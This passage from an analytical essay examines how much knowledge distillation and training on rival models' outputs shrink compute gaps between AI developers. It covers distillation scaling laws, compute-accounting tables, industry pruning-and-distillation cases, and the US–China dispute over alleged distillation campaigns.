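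Later scaling laws cover narrower cases. *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* (2026) studies training in which the teacher grades text the student writes, and its law also includes a limit on how strong a teacher can usefully be. *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression* (2026) fits separate formulas for mathematics, code and question answering, but only for two small Gemma 3 students and budgets of up to 200,000 tokens. Neither can replace the 2025 law for estimating how much a full training run gains from distillation.

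### When ordinary training catches up

Busbridge and colleagues found that distillation helps only up to a threshold in tokens or compute, and that this threshold rises with the student's size. The next table shows the 8-billion-parameter student as it trains for longer with the same 70-billion-parameter teacher. The last two columns use the paper's constants for the frontier and include only the student's training compute, so a value above 100% means the student is below the curve.

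| Student's tokens | Loss, ordinary training | Loss, distilled | Compute still counting, ordinary | Compute still counting, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 billion | 1.999 | 1.944 | 100% | 214% |
| 1 trillion | 1.901 | 1.884 | 65% | 86% |
| 4 trillion | 1.860 | 1.855 | 32% | 35% |
| 16 trillion | 1.836 | 1.837 | 12% | 12% |

At 20 tokens per parameter, the student matches an ordinary compute-optimal run with about twice its compute. The best possible teacher would raise that factor to only about 2.4. At 1 trillion tokens the student is overtrained, and distillation offsets part of the resulting inefficiency without bringing the student below the curve. By 16 trillion tokens the teacher no longer helps. The exact point where it stops helping is uncertain, because the differences in the last two rows are smaller than the law's error. The table starts at 20 tokens per parameter because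 the fitted constants imply implausibly large gains for much shorter runs.

Distillation changes how the student learns but not which functions its 8 billion parameters can represent, so it can't move the student past the limit set by its size. With unlimited data and the best teacher, the student's loss approaches the same floor as in ordinary training, about 1.81 nats, and with any other teacher it ends up higher. The researchers didn't build the matching floors into the formula, so the agreement supports the fit. A compute-optimal run reaches 1.81 nats with about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, so under this law no teacher can make an 8-billion-parameter model match a compute-optimal run larger than that.

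Lu and Liu's measurements suggest a smaller gain. Their best teachers lowered the student's perplexity on familiar text by 4.3%, or 0.044 nats. For a model of the same size trained without a teacher, perplexity fell from 12.1 to 11.5 when the training text grew from 50 to 80 billion tokens. By interpolation between such runs, the best teachers lowered perplexity about as much as training on 1.4 times as many tokens would. One of those teachers, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 80 billion tokens, took about 7.5 times as much compute to train as the student.

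### Whose compute counts

Training a student involves up to three costs:

total FLOP ≈ 6·N_S·D_S + 2·N_T·D_S + 6·N_T·D_T.

N_T is the teacher's parameter count and D_T is its number of training tokens. The first term is the compute for training the student. The second is the compute for running the teacher on the student's text to produce probabilities, which takes 2N_T FLOP per token because the teacher only makes predictions. The third is the compute for training the teacher. For the 8-billion-parameter student trained on 1 trillion tokens and the 70-billion-parameter teacher, the three terms are 4.8 × 10^22, 1.4 × 10^23 and 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP.

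Busbridge and colleagues consider four ways to add them up. The student's frontier-equivalent compute is about 4.1 × 10^22 FLOP in every row of the table, but its apparent efficiency varies sixteenfold.

| What the developer counts | When this is reasonable | Total compute (FLOP) | Compute still counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student only | The teacher's probabilities already exist | 4.8 × 10^22 | 86% |
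| Student and teacher's outputs | The teacher already exists | 1.9 × 10^23 | 22% |
| Student and teacher's training | Many students share stored outputs | 6.4 × 10^23 | 7% |
| All three | The teacher serves one student | 7.8 × 10^23 | 5% |

An 8-billion-parameter model trained without distillation would need roughly 1.7 trillion tokens, or 8 × 10^22 FLOP, to reach the distilled student's loss. Distillation therefore saves about 3 × 10^22 FLOP of student training. Producing the teacher's outputs takes over four times that much compute, so about five similar students would have to share them to offset it. If the developer also trained the teacher only for this purpose, about two dozen students would have to share the outputs.

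A teacher that took less compute to train would change these numbers, but not the general result. Busbridge and colleagues found that when the compute budget includes the teacher's training, distilling a single student never gives a lower loss than using the whole budget to train the student directly. Distillation saves compute when the teacher already exists, is also deployed as a product, or is used to train a whole family of models.

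The paper also estimates that distillation halves the compute needed to bring a 10-billion-parameter student to a loss of 2.2, and saves about a quarter for a 500-million-parameter student at 2.4. It labels these savings as including the teacher's training, but they probably leave it out, because the paper also finds that ordinary training always beats distillation when the teacher's training is counted.

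The best teacher to build also depends on which compute the developer counts. If the developer counts only the compute used to generate the teacher's outputs, the best teacher is small and heavily overtrained, because a smaller model uses less compute per token. If the developer counts only the teacher's training compute, the best teacher is compute-optimal. If both count, the best teacher is close to compute-optimal at small budgets and overtrained at large ones, where it is often only slightly larger than the student.

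How much the follower gains from distillation depends on who runs the teacher. Suppose the follower, with 10^24 FLOP, trains its 96-billion-parameter model on the full output probabilities of the leader's 312-billion-parameter model. Extrapolated to this scale, the law predicts that the follower would reach a loss that would otherwise take 1.9 times its compute, which would reduce the leader's effective advantage from tenfold to about fivefold. But producing the teacher's probabilities for the follower's 1.74 trillion tokens takes about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, more than the follower's whole training run. If the follower has the leader's weights but has to run the teacher itself, it would do slightly better to use that compute for ordinary training.

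### Leading developers distil too

Leading developers use distillation too, as do followers trying to catch up. Google's *Gemma 2* (2024) describes training small models entirely on a larger model's probabilities, and notes that Google also used distillation for Gemini 1.5. Meta made its 1- and 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 models by cutting down Llama 3.1 models and then distilling, according to *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026).

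Developers now commonly prune a model before distilling it. They remove the layers and internal dimensions that matter least, then train what remains to imitate the original. In *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (2024), researchers at Nvidia pruned a 15-billion-parameter model to 4 billion. When the compute budget included producing the teacher's outputs, distilling the pruned model worked better than ordinary retraining or training a new model from scratch. The budget excluded the original model's training, so this is consistent with Busbridge and colleagues' result. *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice* (2024) shows that the method works on other companies' open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral's NeMo 12B. *SlimQwen* (2026) reports that pruning also gives mixture-of-experts models a strong starting point.

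The French company Mistral used a chain of such steps, as Liu, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) describe in *Ministral 3*. They pruned the 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small 3.1 to 14 billion parameters and distilled it, then repeated the process for 8 billion and 3 billion, always with the original model as the teacher. The three models trained on 1 to 3 trillion tokens, while Alibaba's Qwen 3 models trained on 36 trillion. On benchmarks they are close:

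| Model | MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) | TriviaQA (facts) | MATH (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 82.0 | 74.9 | 67.6 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 83.7 | 70.3 | 62.0 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 79.3 | 68.1 | 62.6 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 79.4 | 63.9 | 57.6 |

By the 6ND estimate, Mistral's 14-billion-parameter model got similar results to Qwen 3 14B with 12 to 36 times less compute. Much of that apparent efficiency comes from the parent model, since Mistral's model inherited its weights and learned from its outputs. Part of it also reflects how overtrained Qwen 3 14B is, at about 2,600 tokens per parameter.

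Mistral also ran into the capacity gap. Its larger and more capable Mistral Medium 3 was a worse teacher than Mistral Small 3.1 in the main training run, even without counting the larger teacher's extra compute. In later fine-tuning, however, the students benefited from the stronger teacher. For the 3-billion-parameter student, a teacher already tuned to follow instructions gave better results in mathematics and code than its base version, with little difference in factual knowledge.

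Nvidia's *Nemotron-H* (2025) is a more extreme case. Its 47-billion-parameter model was pruned from a 56-billion-parameter one and then distilled from it on 63 billion tokens, or 1.3 per parameter. By 6ND, this final stage took about 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP, less than half the compute of the 8-billion-parameter student in the example. The compute of a pruned model's distillation run is therefore almost useless for predicting where the model should be on the curve.

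Few developers publish all three costs. Panferov, Melikidze and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization*, give enough detail to calculate them. They used Apertus 8B, an open model trained on 15 trillion tokens, to teach three new models from scratch on 1.7 trillion tokens. They ran the teacher once over the text, kept the 256 most likely tokens at each position and reused these outputs for all three students. After compression, the files took up 1.5 petabytes. The paper's own FLOP figures are about half of those below, which use the formula for the three costs:

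| Stage | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Training the 8-billion-parameter teacher | 7.3 × 10^23 |
| Producing the teacher's outputs once | 2.8 × 10^22 |
| Training the 0.5-billion-parameter student | 0.4 × 10^22 |
| Training the 1.5-billion-parameter student | 1.5 × 10^22 |
| Training the 4-billion-parameter student | 3.9 × 10^22 |

Training the three students and generating the teacher outputs they shared took about 12% of the teacher's training compute. The largest Apertus student averaged 61.5% on six benchmarks, against 60.9% for SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model trained with about 2 × 10^23 FLOP. The student used a third of SmolLM3's compute, even when all the compute for generating the outputs is included. Adding the teacher's training raises the total to four times SmolLM3's. Benchmark averages are only a rough substitute for loss, but whether the student looks more compute-efficient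 than SmolLM3 clearly depends on whether the teacher's training is counted.

If a leader and a follower both distil their small models from larger models of their own, the effect on the apparent compute ratio partly cancels. It doesn't cancel for a leader's largest model, which has no stronger teacher. Lu and Liu tested weaker teachers on an 8-billion-parameter student, training every model on 50 billion tokens. All three smaller teachers worsened the student's perplexity on text like its training data by 0.6% to 3.2%, but improved it on other kinds of text by 1.4% to 4.8%. A leader can therefore get some general benefit from its previous models, but probably not a lower loss on text like its training data, whereas a follower with access to a stronger model's probabilities can get both.

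## How much do followers gain from the outputs of rivals' models?

Most leading companies keep their best models closed, so a follower can't download one and see its probabilities. It can only send prompts and train on the answers. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert says this makes distillation in the strict sense impossible, and that "synthetic data" describes the practice better. Most companies and governments still call it distillation.

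### Text instead of probabilities

The distillation law doesn't cover training on the text of a rival's model, partly because generated text is a noisier signal than the model's probabilities. If a teacher gives "tea" a 45% probability of being the next word, estimating that figure to within five percentage points from text alone takes about a hundred continuations of the same sentence.

Followers also train their models on different text from that used in the controlled experiments. In those experiments, the student trained on ordinary web text along with the teacher's predictions. A follower trains its model on a rival model's answers to prompts the follower chose, often in mathematics or programming. This lowers the model's loss on similar answers, but its loss on ordinary web text may stay the same or rise.

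The amounts of generated text are also too small to lower the loss on ordinary text much. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese company MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude. By comparison, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. With the 2024 constants, another 100 billion tokens of ordinary text would lower the loss of a model like Kimi K2 by about 0.00007 nats. If each generated token were worth ten ordinary ones, the gain would be only 0.0007 nats. Any substantial benefit has to appear in what the model can do and won't show on a loss curve.

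Developers mostly use text from rivals' models late in training. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, describes this text as starting material for mid-training (a late phase of the main run, on selected text) and for fine-tuning on example answers. The essay attributes the large jumps in ability to the reinforcement learning that follows, which uses problems with checkable answers.

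A small amount of text from a rival's model can still save a lot of compute during reinforcement learning, because a model learns from reinforcement only when it sometimes succeeds. A model that solves one problem in a thousand needs about a thousand attempts for each success, but only about ten if training on a rival's worked solutions first raises its success rate to one in ten.

The alternative to a rival's outputs is often text written by paid experts. The Zyphra essay says that developers, including Zyphra, prefer to distil because it is far cheaper and gives much of the same quality. Some of the gain is therefore a saving of money and time, and a follower that lost access could make up part of the loss by hiring people.

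### From copying style to copying skill

Early attempts to train models on a rival's outputs worked badly. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2024), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data, much of it conversations with ChatGPT. Human raters judged the results competitive with ChatGPT. But on benchmarks, the models closed little or none of the gap on tasks that their training data didn't cover well. They had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style but not its accuracy, and raters often didn't notice the difference.

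In the study, imitation worked better when the data targeted a particular task, and the researchers expected that much more data or a stronger base model could narrow the general gap. Followers now start from much stronger base models, collect up to hundreds of times more text and aim it at particular skills. The text often includes the steps of a solution, from which a model learns more than from a final answer, and followers can use a program to discard wrong solutions.

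The best public evidence comes from DeepSeek, which used its reasoning model R1 to generate about 800,000 examples and fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on them. At about 5,000 tokens each, the examples total about 4 billion tokens. DeepSeek's paper describes ordinary fine-tuning on the generated text, which is closer to the situation of a follower training on a rival's outputs than Epoch AI's description, in which the Qwen models learned from R1's full probabilities.

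The scores below are from Epoch AI. AIME is a math competition for strong high-school students. The compute column is calculated as 6ND, assuming that every Qwen2.5 model was trained on 18 trillion tokens.

| Model | Pre-training compute (FLOP) | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 3.3 × 10^24 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student, 32 billion parameters | 3.5 × 10^24 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
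| Student, 14 billion | 1.5 × 10^24 | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student, 7 billion | 7.6 × 10^23 | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5 billion | 1.6 × 10^23 | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student comes close to R1, but its base model took about as much compute to train as R1's, so it doesn't show that distillation can make up for a compute gap. The 7-billion-parameter student is more informative because it had less than a quarter of R1's pre-training compute. It nearly matches R1 on MATH but is 22 points behind on GPQA Diamond, where guessing alone would score 25%. The MATH scores of the two smallest students also overstate their general ability, because they started from versions of Qwen2.5 specialised in mathematics.

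DeepSeek also ran a control, giving the 32-billion-parameter base model large-scale reinforcement learning without R1's examples. The control scored 47.0% on AIME, 91.6% on MATH and 55.0% on GPQA Diamond. The model trained on R1's outputs scored 26 points higher on AIME, but only 3 points higher on MATH and 7 on GPQA Diamond. These differences measure the gain from a stronger model's text, but they can't yet be converted into a compute saving because nobody reported how much more training the control would have needed to catch up.

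### Epoch AI's estimate for developers short of compute

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, published in April 2026, asks whether a company with a tenth of the leaders' compute can compete by using it more efficiently. It considers three ways to do this: inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods and training on the outputs of the leaders' models. Each narrows the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader.

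Talent alone probably doesn't meet that test. Scarce compute pushes a company to use it more efficiently, and Epoch AI credits DeepSeek with real innovations. But testing new ideas also takes compute, and AI companies use most of theirs for experiments. Leading companies can also pay more. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living.

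Copying methods is quicker than inventing them. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one, o1, some with several times less compute. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 used 4 × 10^24 FLOP and speculatively guesses that o1 used ten times as much. But leaders can copy too, especially from followers who publish their methods and weights. A follower that learns of a method when a model comes out may also need about three months for a new training run, during which the leader keeps improving.

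Epoch AI considers training on leaders' outputs the most promising of the three. From models trained on R1's outputs, it infers that this method reduces the pre-training compute needed by several times on GPQA Diamond and by several orders of magnitude on MATH, but it distrusts these estimates because they differ so much. It also cites Olmo 3, an open model that beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only one part of Olmo 3's training recipe, so a factor of six is an upper bound on distillation's contribution. Epoch AI also looks at OpenAI's smaller "mini" models, which probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they were distilled from. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time.

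Based on this evidence, Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap by a factor of several but doesn't close it. If the gain is three- to fivefold, a tenfold compute lead looks like a two- to threefold lead on benchmarks. The loss formula should leave this gain out, because the lead there is still close to tenfold.

The estimate could be too high for general ability. Distilled models often do well on the benchmarks their developers targeted and worse elsewhere. OpenAI's mini models are weak at recalling facts, as were the models that imitated ChatGPT. Leaders can also withhold their strongest models. A follower still has to build its own reinforcement learning, since examples from a teacher can't replace practice across many kinds of task.

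### What the American agencies allege

The most detailed official accusation is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory that the NSA, CISA and FBI issued on 8 September. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say these companies have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, against the providers' terms of use and probably with the Chinese government's awareness.

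The agencies go beyond saying that distillation happened and call it "the critical core" of the companies' model development. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but scale is weak evidence of effect, and billions of tokens are a tiny share of what these companies train on. The advisory's executive summary says that distillation makes development significantly faster and cheaper, but gives no figure for either. The skills it lists, such as software engineering, agentic functions and fine-tuning, are consistent with the distilled text being used late in training.

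The advisory's dates are hard to reconcile with its list of models. It says that DeepSeek distilled a dozen or so American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. Those two could have contributed to later versions of DeepSeek's models, but not to the original R1, which was released in January 2025.

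The timing is also disputed for Moonshot's Kimi K3, which the agencies say was trained on a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Michael Kratsios, a White House official, made a similar claim in July, and a Moonshot employee replied that Fable had come out only 15 days before K3 (Wallstreetcn, *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*). The blogger scaling01 puts the interval at 37 days (*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*).

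Both intervals are too short for a full training run, so Fable's outputs can't explain K3's base model, but either could be long enough for fine-tuning. For a model with Kimi K2's 32 billion active parameters, one pass over 4 billion tokens takes about 8 × 10^20 FLOP, or 0.03% of the compute for K2's main run. A thousand modern chips could do it in under an hour, which is less time than it would take to collect and check the text.

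### China's replies

China's commerce ministry rejected the accusations as groundless, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). A spokesperson called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use, including on Chinese models, and promised countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese firms. In Xinhua's account, the spokesperson didn't say whether the six companies had trained on American models' outputs.

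China's foreign ministry attributed the country's progress to technological self-reliance. ABC News reported in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to a request for comment. In *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, published in the state-run Global Times, Chen and Li (2026) objected that the advisory offered no evidence.

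*US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reported that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models. When both sides borrow, their gains partly cancel in a compute comparison, but the follower probably still gains more because it can learn from stronger teacher models.

### What the published counts can show

OpenAI has made similar accusations, but the detailed counts come from Anthropic. According to a memo from Fudan University, Anthropic's first announcement, on 23 February 2026, attributed over 16 million exchanges with Claude to three Chinese companies. A second announcement, in June, added Alibaba. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the think tank SCSP, collects the figures and labels them as allegations by the provider that nobody has independently verified.

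The third column below applies the rough figure of 10,000 tokens per exchange that Epoch AI takes from Lambert.

| Company | Exchanges, according to Anthropic | Tokens (estimate) | Compared with a known training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million | 288 billion | 0.8% of Qwen 3's 36 trillion |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | 130 billion | – |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | 34 billion | 0.2% of Kimi K2's 15.5 trillion |
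| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | 1.5 billion | 0.01% of DeepSeek-V3's 14.8 trillion |

For three of the companies, the estimates are well above the 4 billion tokens that were enough for the R1 students, so a real effect on reasoning and coding is plausible. DeepSeek's total is less than half of those 4 billion tokens. On Anthropic's figures alone, Claude looks more like a supplementary source for DeepSeek than a core one, though DeepSeek may have used other American models far more.

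Anthropic can count the requests that reach its own servers, but it has to infer which companies sent them. Only the accused companies know how much of the text they trained on and how much it helped. Anthropic nevertheless argues that Chinese laboratories have stayed close only because of talent, loopholes in export controls and distillation. Because Anthropic sells the models and campaigns for tighter controls, its explanation deserves more caution than its count of requests.

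One way for outsiders to look for signs that a model trained on a rival's outputs is to compare the words that different models overuse and build a family tree from the similarities. Epoch AI mentions that such a tree could suggest DeepSeek moved from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Google's, but it doesn't know how much weight to give this. It has also heard suggestions that Anthropic's models trained on DeepSeek's text. Even a reliable family tree would show only that some text passed between models, not how much the model trained on that text improved.

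Modern data pipelines make the contribution of rivals' outputs even harder to isolate. In an example from Lambert's *The distillation panic* (Interconnects), a developer uses a GPT model to produce data, trains a small model on that data to convert PDF files into clean text, and then uses the small model to prepare a large training set. The words in that set come from the original documents, but the developer might not have had the set without GPT.

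### How much is the followers' own work?

Several analysts think distillation explains less of China's progress than the advisory implies. Toner (2026) told the US Senate Judiciary Committee in April that distillation clearly gives a boost, but that other factors are at least as important, including innovation by Chinese scientists and theft by other means. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, treats distillation as one of three ways around the chip shortage, alongside industrial espionage and getting more computing power. After the July accusation against Kimi K3, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that researchers pointed to a lack of evidence and that some credited the model's technical innovations.

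The timing gives these analysts some support. In SCSP's approximate reading of a benchmark index, the gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, and most of that drop came before the campaigns that the agencies describe. The gap then widened to 9 points by November 2025. However, many other things changed in those years, and SCSP warns that convergence doesn't establish causation.

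A distilled model is also no longer certain to be worse than its source. A White House memorandum of April 2026 said that models from unauthorised distillation don't match the full performance of their sources. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this had been true a few months earlier but was not always true now, citing the cybersecurity abilities of Z.AI's GLM 5.1. A follower can distil from several models and then do its own reinforcement learning, so a model that beats one of its sources on some tasks may still have depended on that source to get started.

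The companies' own research is a more plausible main source of their progress than distillation, because the base models and the reinforcement learning are largely their own work. But nobody has measured either share, so both claims are judgements.

### What would happen if the leaders slowed down?

How much of China's AI capability derives from American work matters for policy, because several American AI leaders now favour slowing development at the frontier. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (1 December 2026), tilmanr and Schaeffer argue that the useful question is how far behind Chinese models would be if American companies slowed down. They divide Chinese capabilities into a homegrown part, from domestic compute, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States, including through smuggled chips, espionage and distillation. They single out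 distillation because its influence is plausibly large and it is comparatively easy to fix.

A simple model shows why today's lag can't answer their question. Suppose the leader improves by g units a year. The follower improves by h units through its own efforts, plus s units for every unit by which it trails, because a better rival has more to teach. The gap then settles at

(g − h)/s.

Two very different followers can have the same lag. The numbers below are illustrative and chosen to give a lag of three months, close to the 93 days that *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

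| | Mostly homegrown | Mostly derived |
|---|---|---|
| Follower's own progress, h | 9 | 2 |
| Progress per unit of gap, s | 0.4 | 3.2 |
| Gap when the leader improves by 10 a year | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| If the leader slows to 5 a year | Follower catches up in about seven months | Gap settles at about 0.9 |

A leader that slows down loses its lead over a follower that advances independently, but keeps a smaller lead over one that depends on the leader's models. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) assumes the second case when it argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, by leaving them weaker models to distil from and less to steal.

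In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) considers compute a more durable advantage than a research lead, because copying a model's outputs doesn't give a follower the chips to run more experiments or serve more users. Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times China's AI compute but leads in research by only a few months, and that distillation or theft could erase much of that research lead overnight.

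### An experiment that would measure the gain

Researchers could measure the gain in compute terms using a set of base models trained with the same recipe but different amounts of compute, say from 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP. They would fine-tune two versions of each model, one on example answers from human experts or the model itself, and the other on the same number of tokens from a much stronger model. They would then give both versions the same amount of reinforcement learning and evaluate them on the same new tests, including some in subjects that the stronger model's text didn't cover.

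Let S_own(C) be the score of the first version at training compute C, and S_rival(C) the score of the second. The gain is the factor G for which

S_own(G·C) = S_rival(C).

If a 10^23 FLOP model trained with the rival's text scores as well as a 4 × 10^23 FLOP model trained without it, G is 4, and a tenfold compute lead is equivalent to a 2.5-fold lead on that test. Repeating the measurement at different compute levels would show whether G shrinks as the follower approaches its teacher. Varying the amount of rival text from 1 billion to 100 billion tokens would show how much the gain requires, and measuring every model's loss on ordinary text would check that the gain appears mainly in task scores rather than in loss.

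With an open-weight teacher, the researchers could also train a third version on the same answers with the teacher's full probabilities, to measure what followers lose by seeing only text. The hardest part might be keeping the first version free of rivals' outputs, because web text collected since 2022 contains a lot of chatbot writing. The researchers would need older text or a corpus whose origins they know.

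## Does the compute ratio predict the gap between real developers?

A direct test would measure the loss of several developers' base models on the same new text and plot it against training compute. This is hard because leading developers rarely publish losses or compute figures, and outsiders can't measure a closed model's loss without access to its probabilities.

Published losses are also hard to compare because tokenisers differ. In an example from a contest for very small models (*Parameter Golf*, 2026), a vocabulary of 1,024 tokens averages about 2.4 bytes per token, and one of 8,192 tokens about 3.7. Two models that predict text equally well, at 1 bit per byte, would then have losses of 1.66 and 2.56 nats per token. Large models' vocabularies differ less, but a 2.5% difference in bytes per token is enough to hide the improvement in loss from having ten times the compute of a follower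 with 10^24 FLOP.

Researchers have partly solved these problems for open models. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (Choshen, Zhang and Andreas, 2024) collected losses and benchmark results for 485 published models and fitted more than 1,000 scaling laws to them. Model families scaled differently, but often similarly enough to predict a new model's performance from a single other model with the same architecture, using constants from other families' scaling laws. This suggests that different developers' curves often have similar shapes but different heights.

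### Many developers on one plot

Most comparisons between developers use benchmark scores instead of loss. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, compared 77 base models from 21 families. A single general score explained nearly 80% of the variation in their benchmark results. Within each family f, this score S rose in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

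S = θ_f·log C + ν_f.

The fit was close within families (R² above 0.9), but each family had its own slope θ_f and starting level ν_f. A compute ratio therefore predicts the gap between two sizes of Llama well. To compare Llama with Qwen, an analyst also needs to know each family's slope and starting level.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses thousands of fine-tuned models to estimate the score that only the top 2% exceed at each level of pre-training compute, rather than the average score. At 10^24 FLOP, this score is 56% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, and 54% on the hardest MATH problems. It rose steadily with compute, and on four of six benchmarks the estimates also held for models released in the following months. In mathematics, the score kept rising over time.

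Base models' scores followed compute less consistently, and models with more compute sometimes scored lower than those with less. Compute is therefore a better guide to what a developer could achieve than to how a particular model performed. Even for the boundary, knowing the compute helped only moderately. On later models, the average calibration error was 2.2%, compared with 3.6% for a boundary that ignored compute.

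### How large are the differences in recipe?

The most direct estimate of each developer's efficiency comes from Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* They fitted one regression to 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025:

ln(y/(1 − y)) = β₀ + β·log₁₀C + δ_t + ν_j + ε.

In this equation, y is the MMLU-Pro score corrected for guessing, δ_t is the progress all developers share by period t, ν_j is developer j's advantage, and ε is the variation specific to each model. A tenfold increase in compute raises the left side by β = 0.79, so developer j's advantage is equivalent to multiplying its compute by 10^(ν_j/β).

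The table converts the published coefficients in this way. All factors are relative to a group of small developers, and the ranges cover one standard error in ν_j.

| Developer | Compute factor | Range |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 2.3 | 1.2–4.4 |
| Meta | 4.8 | 2.1–11 |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 7.0 | 3.9–13 |
| Anthropic | 8.7 | 1.3–60 |
| OpenAI | 10.5 | 1.4–79 |
| Microsoft | 60.5 | 47–78 |
| Nvidia | 61 | 50–76 |

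Taken literally, the regression's estimates imply that a tenfold compute lead for OpenAI over DeepSeek would act like a 46-fold lead. But the ranges for the closed developers are too wide to establish which of the two companies was more efficient.

The two largest factors probably include compute that the regression doesn't count. Nvidia's Minitron 4B is the smallest major-developer model in the data to reach a score of 15%, with 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP. That figure excludes the compute used to train the larger model that Nvidia pruned and distilled to make it. Microsoft trained its Phi models partly on synthetic text written by another model. Mertens and colleagues list teacher models among the possible sources of a developer's advantage.

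These advantages also seem to occur mostly in small models. When the researchers fitted only the 61 models from major developers with above-median compute, Microsoft's advantage over DeepSeek fell from 26-fold to 1.3-fold, while OpenAI's stayed at about fourfold.

Models from the same developer also differ widely in efficiency. After accounting for compute, period and developer, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would need 41 times as much compute to match one at the 90th percentile. If these differences follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a model with ten times the compute of another from the same developer and period would score higher about 87% of the time, and one with a hundred times the compute would almost always score higher. Some of this variation comes from fine-tuning, because the data include many fine-tuned versions of the same base models.

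Mertens and colleagues nevertheless conclude that compute explains 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier. The two results are compatible because the frontier comparison covers a 5,000-fold increase in compute, from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, and few other differences matter much over that range. Two rivals in the same year usually differ in compute by a factor of ten to a hundred, and differences in efficiency can be that large.

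The frontier result also depends on an uncertain compute estimate for GPT-4.5. The dataset lists 4 × 10^27 FLOP, eight times the largest run in Epoch AI's records. The researchers relied on estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai for large closed models, but compute remained the main driver of frontier progress when they left those models out.

### From a compute ratio to a lag in months

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. It uses a statistical model to jointly estimate each AI model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty, so models can be compared even if they were evaluated on different benchmarks. On this index, Epoch AI found that from 2023 to the end of 2025, the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones by an average of 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14 months.

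Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index, between January and May 2026. This figure counts an open model as having caught up unless the closed one is significantly better. If the open model must score higher, the lag is six months. So although nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, the three-month difference between the Chinese lag and the four-month open-weight lag doesn't show that China has narrowed the gap.

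The same data show how loosely compute and scores are related:

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 142.0 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 145.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148.2 |

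Kimi K2.5 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4 with less than a third of its compute, because methods improved in the three years between them. But Grok 4 and GPT-5 came out a month apart, so time doesn't explain why Grok 4 scored slightly lower with an estimated 7.6 times as much compute. Epoch AI calls both compute estimates speculative, and each score is uncertain by several points.

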